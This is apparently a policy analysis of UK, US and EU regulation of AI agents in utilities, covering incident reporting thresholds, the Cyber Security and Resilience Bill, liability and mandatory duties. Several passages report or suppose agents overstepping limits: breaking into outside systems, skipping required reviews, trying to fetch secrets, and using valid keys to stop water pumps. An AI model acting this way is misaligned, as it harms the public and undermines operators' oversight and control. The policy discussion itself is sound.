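British operators still work under the Network and Information Systems Regulations of 2018, which require "appropriate and proportionate" security and a report within 72 hours of an incident that significantly affects the service. An agent's error could qualify, since the cause does not have to be an attack. But the regulations automatically cover only large operators. The threshold for drinking water is 200,000 people, so the fictional utility, which serves 144,000, would not be covered unless the regulator designated it individually. The threshold for electricity generation is two gigawatts, including the capacity of affiliated companies. The operator of the small gas plant that hackers stopped in July may therefore have had no duty under these regulations.

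The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would update the regulations to cover large data centres, many IT service companies, critical suppliers, and companies that remotely control at least 300 megawatts of consumer appliances such as car chargers, according to Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School*. Regulated organisations would have to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026. The bill was not yet law at the start of December.

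The government changed its position on AI while the bill was in Parliament. In February a minister asked an MP to withdraw an amendment on reporting AI failures, because the bill was "technology-agnostic" and should not put one source of risk above others (TheyWorkForYou, *Clause 15*). On 12 October, after disclosures over the summer about agents breaking into outside systems, the AI minister told Parliament that the country must prepare for agents that "act beyond their instructions" and that the government would consider using the bill to protect essential services (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*).

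According to *Cyber security*, an opinion article by Miller, the resulting clause would allow officials to collect details about incidents that stem from a "loss of oversight or control" over an agent. Miller, whose company HelmGuard found its own agents skipping required reviews, objects that nobody can lose oversight they never had. When an MP asked for an example of what the clause would capture, the minister said he might have to write to her. It is unclear, for example, whether the clause would cover an agent that uses a valid key to stop 12 pumps. The utility would plainly have lost control of its pumps, but it could claim that the agent did only what its permissions allowed.

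### Where the rules bind

| Sector | Binding rule on an agent's access today | Must the operator report the agent's own error? |
|---|---|---|
| US grid, high and medium impact | Access by need, recorded reasons for connections | Only large outages |
| US grid, low impact | Necessary connections only; control of vendor access | Only large outages |
| US drinking water | None; risk assessment every five years above 3,300 people | No federal cyber report |
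| US pipelines and railways under TSA directives | Least privilege | Yes, while the cause is unclear |
| US traffic signals | None at federal level | No |
| EU energy, water and transport | Access control in proportion to risk (NIS2) | Yes, if the disruption is severe |
| UK energy, water and transport, large operators | Security in proportion to risk | Yes, if the effect on the service is significant |

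For everything else, operators have only voluntary guidance, such as the allied principles on AI in plants and the advice on zero trust.

### Who is liable when the agent had permission

An agent that uses a valid key to stop pumps has not broken into anything, so laws against hacking are little help to the people who lost their water. Because the law does not treat the agent as a person who can be sued, the possible defendants are the utility, the company that supplied the agent and any contractor who set it up.

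Regulators will normally hold the utility responsible. NERC, TSA and the European authorities place their duties on the operator, and hiring a contractor or buying an agent does not transfer them. Customers have a harder time holding the utility responsible, because in an American negligence case they would generally have to show that it failed to take reasonable care. Voluntary guidance may still matter in such a case, because a lawyer can ask why the utility gave an agent broad access when six government agencies had advised against it. However, many American waterworks belong to local governments, which often have some legal immunity, and private utilities' contracts often limit what they owe for an interruption. British water companies, with some exceptions, owe customers small fixed payments when an interruption lasts long enough, and customers do not have to prove fault.

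The utility may then try to recover its losses from the supplier, but the contract may not allow it. One large AI provider's updated terms make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes, according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). The same article describes a bill, the AI Agent Accountability Act, which two American senators announced on 1 October 2026. It would expose the builders and business users of agents to civil and criminal liability when an agent hacks something. As described, the bill would not cover an agent that stops its own utility's pumps.

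Mayer Brown's *Key Cybersecurity Contract Provisions For Securing Agentic AI* (2026) explains that when an agent causes harm without an attacker, it is unclear whether the parties should call this a security incident, a product defect or an inherent limit of the technology. The classification can determine which terms of the supplier contract apply, including deadlines and caps on damages. A utility can settle the question beforehand by defining an agent's unexpected action as an incident that the supplier must report and help investigate. A small town buying a standard product probably has little power to negotiate such a clause.

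In the EU, a new product liability directive covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. People can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence if a defective agent injures them or damages their private property. The directive does not cover a business's lost sales during a water outage. The Commission withdrew its proposal on AI liability, so national law decides most other claims. If the agent worked as designed but the utility gave it too much access, the manufacturer can argue that its product had no defect.

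### The case for and against new mandatory rules

Customers of a waterworks cannot switch to a more careful one, so competition does little to discourage utilities from taking risks. Voluntary effort has a poor record too, since most of the American water systems the EPA inspected were breaking even the light law they had. Operators also have no duty to share the early warnings that agents produce. Miller reports that one of HelmGuard's agents tried to fetch secrets from live systems and that the company's defences stopped it. Under the British bill, the company would not have to report the attempt, although other utilities using the same agent would have good reason to want to know about it.

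Opponents' best evidence comes from CIRCIA. CISA estimated that its proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations (Mondaq, *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*, 2026). Companies objected that it would flood the agency with reports of minor events, duplicate other rules and collect sensitive details from victims (Mondaq, *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The rule has since missed several deadlines. In a town with one public works crew, filling in forms also takes time away from disconnecting exposed controllers.

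Legislators could write the wrong requirements into law. NERC concluded that its standards have not kept up with changes in the grid, in either their scope or how quickly they are revised, and language models change faster than grids. Rules that require a particular kind of human approval could force operators to keep it even after tired reviewers have stopped taking it seriously. The British minister's earlier preference for technology-neutral law therefore had some merit, although such a law must still be clear enough that it covers agents' errors.

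Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause the government proposed in October would give it very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had the opposite concern, that reporting duties might bind only the operators who suffer an incident and not the AI companies (quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Her point is stronger for a waterworks, because an operator can report that its agent stopped the pumps, but often only the developer can find out why and whether other customers' agents might do the same.

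Parliament also considered an emergency "kill switch" for AI. The government rejected it, saying that blocking models at home would not stop people building or misusing them elsewhere, according to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*. The article, by an executive at a data company, recommends that organisations find out which credentials an agent can reach and make sure they can revoke each one separately. This is sound advice for a waterworks, because shutting off every AI system at once could also stop the agent drafting the night's pumping schedule.

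AWWA supports a middle course for US water systems, in which the industry would write the standards through a body modelled on NERC and the EPA would approve and oversee them. Members of Congress introduced a bill for this in 2025. Such a body would answer the objection that sanitary inspectors lack expertise, and it could set lighter duties for small towns. But NERC's experience suggests that an industry-written system may leave most equipment in the class with the lightest requirements, and the water systems that the July attackers found open were small ones.

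The case for a short list of duties is much stronger than the case for a broad AI law. A rule could require every utility to keep controllers off the public internet, give each agent its own identity, and record what its credential permits and why. These duties do not depend on how a particular model works, and the July attacks and the American grid standards suggest that they are useful and feasible. Reporting requirements could follow the European approach and apply whenever service is lost, even if the utility does not yet know whether its agent made a mistake or followed an intruder's instructions.
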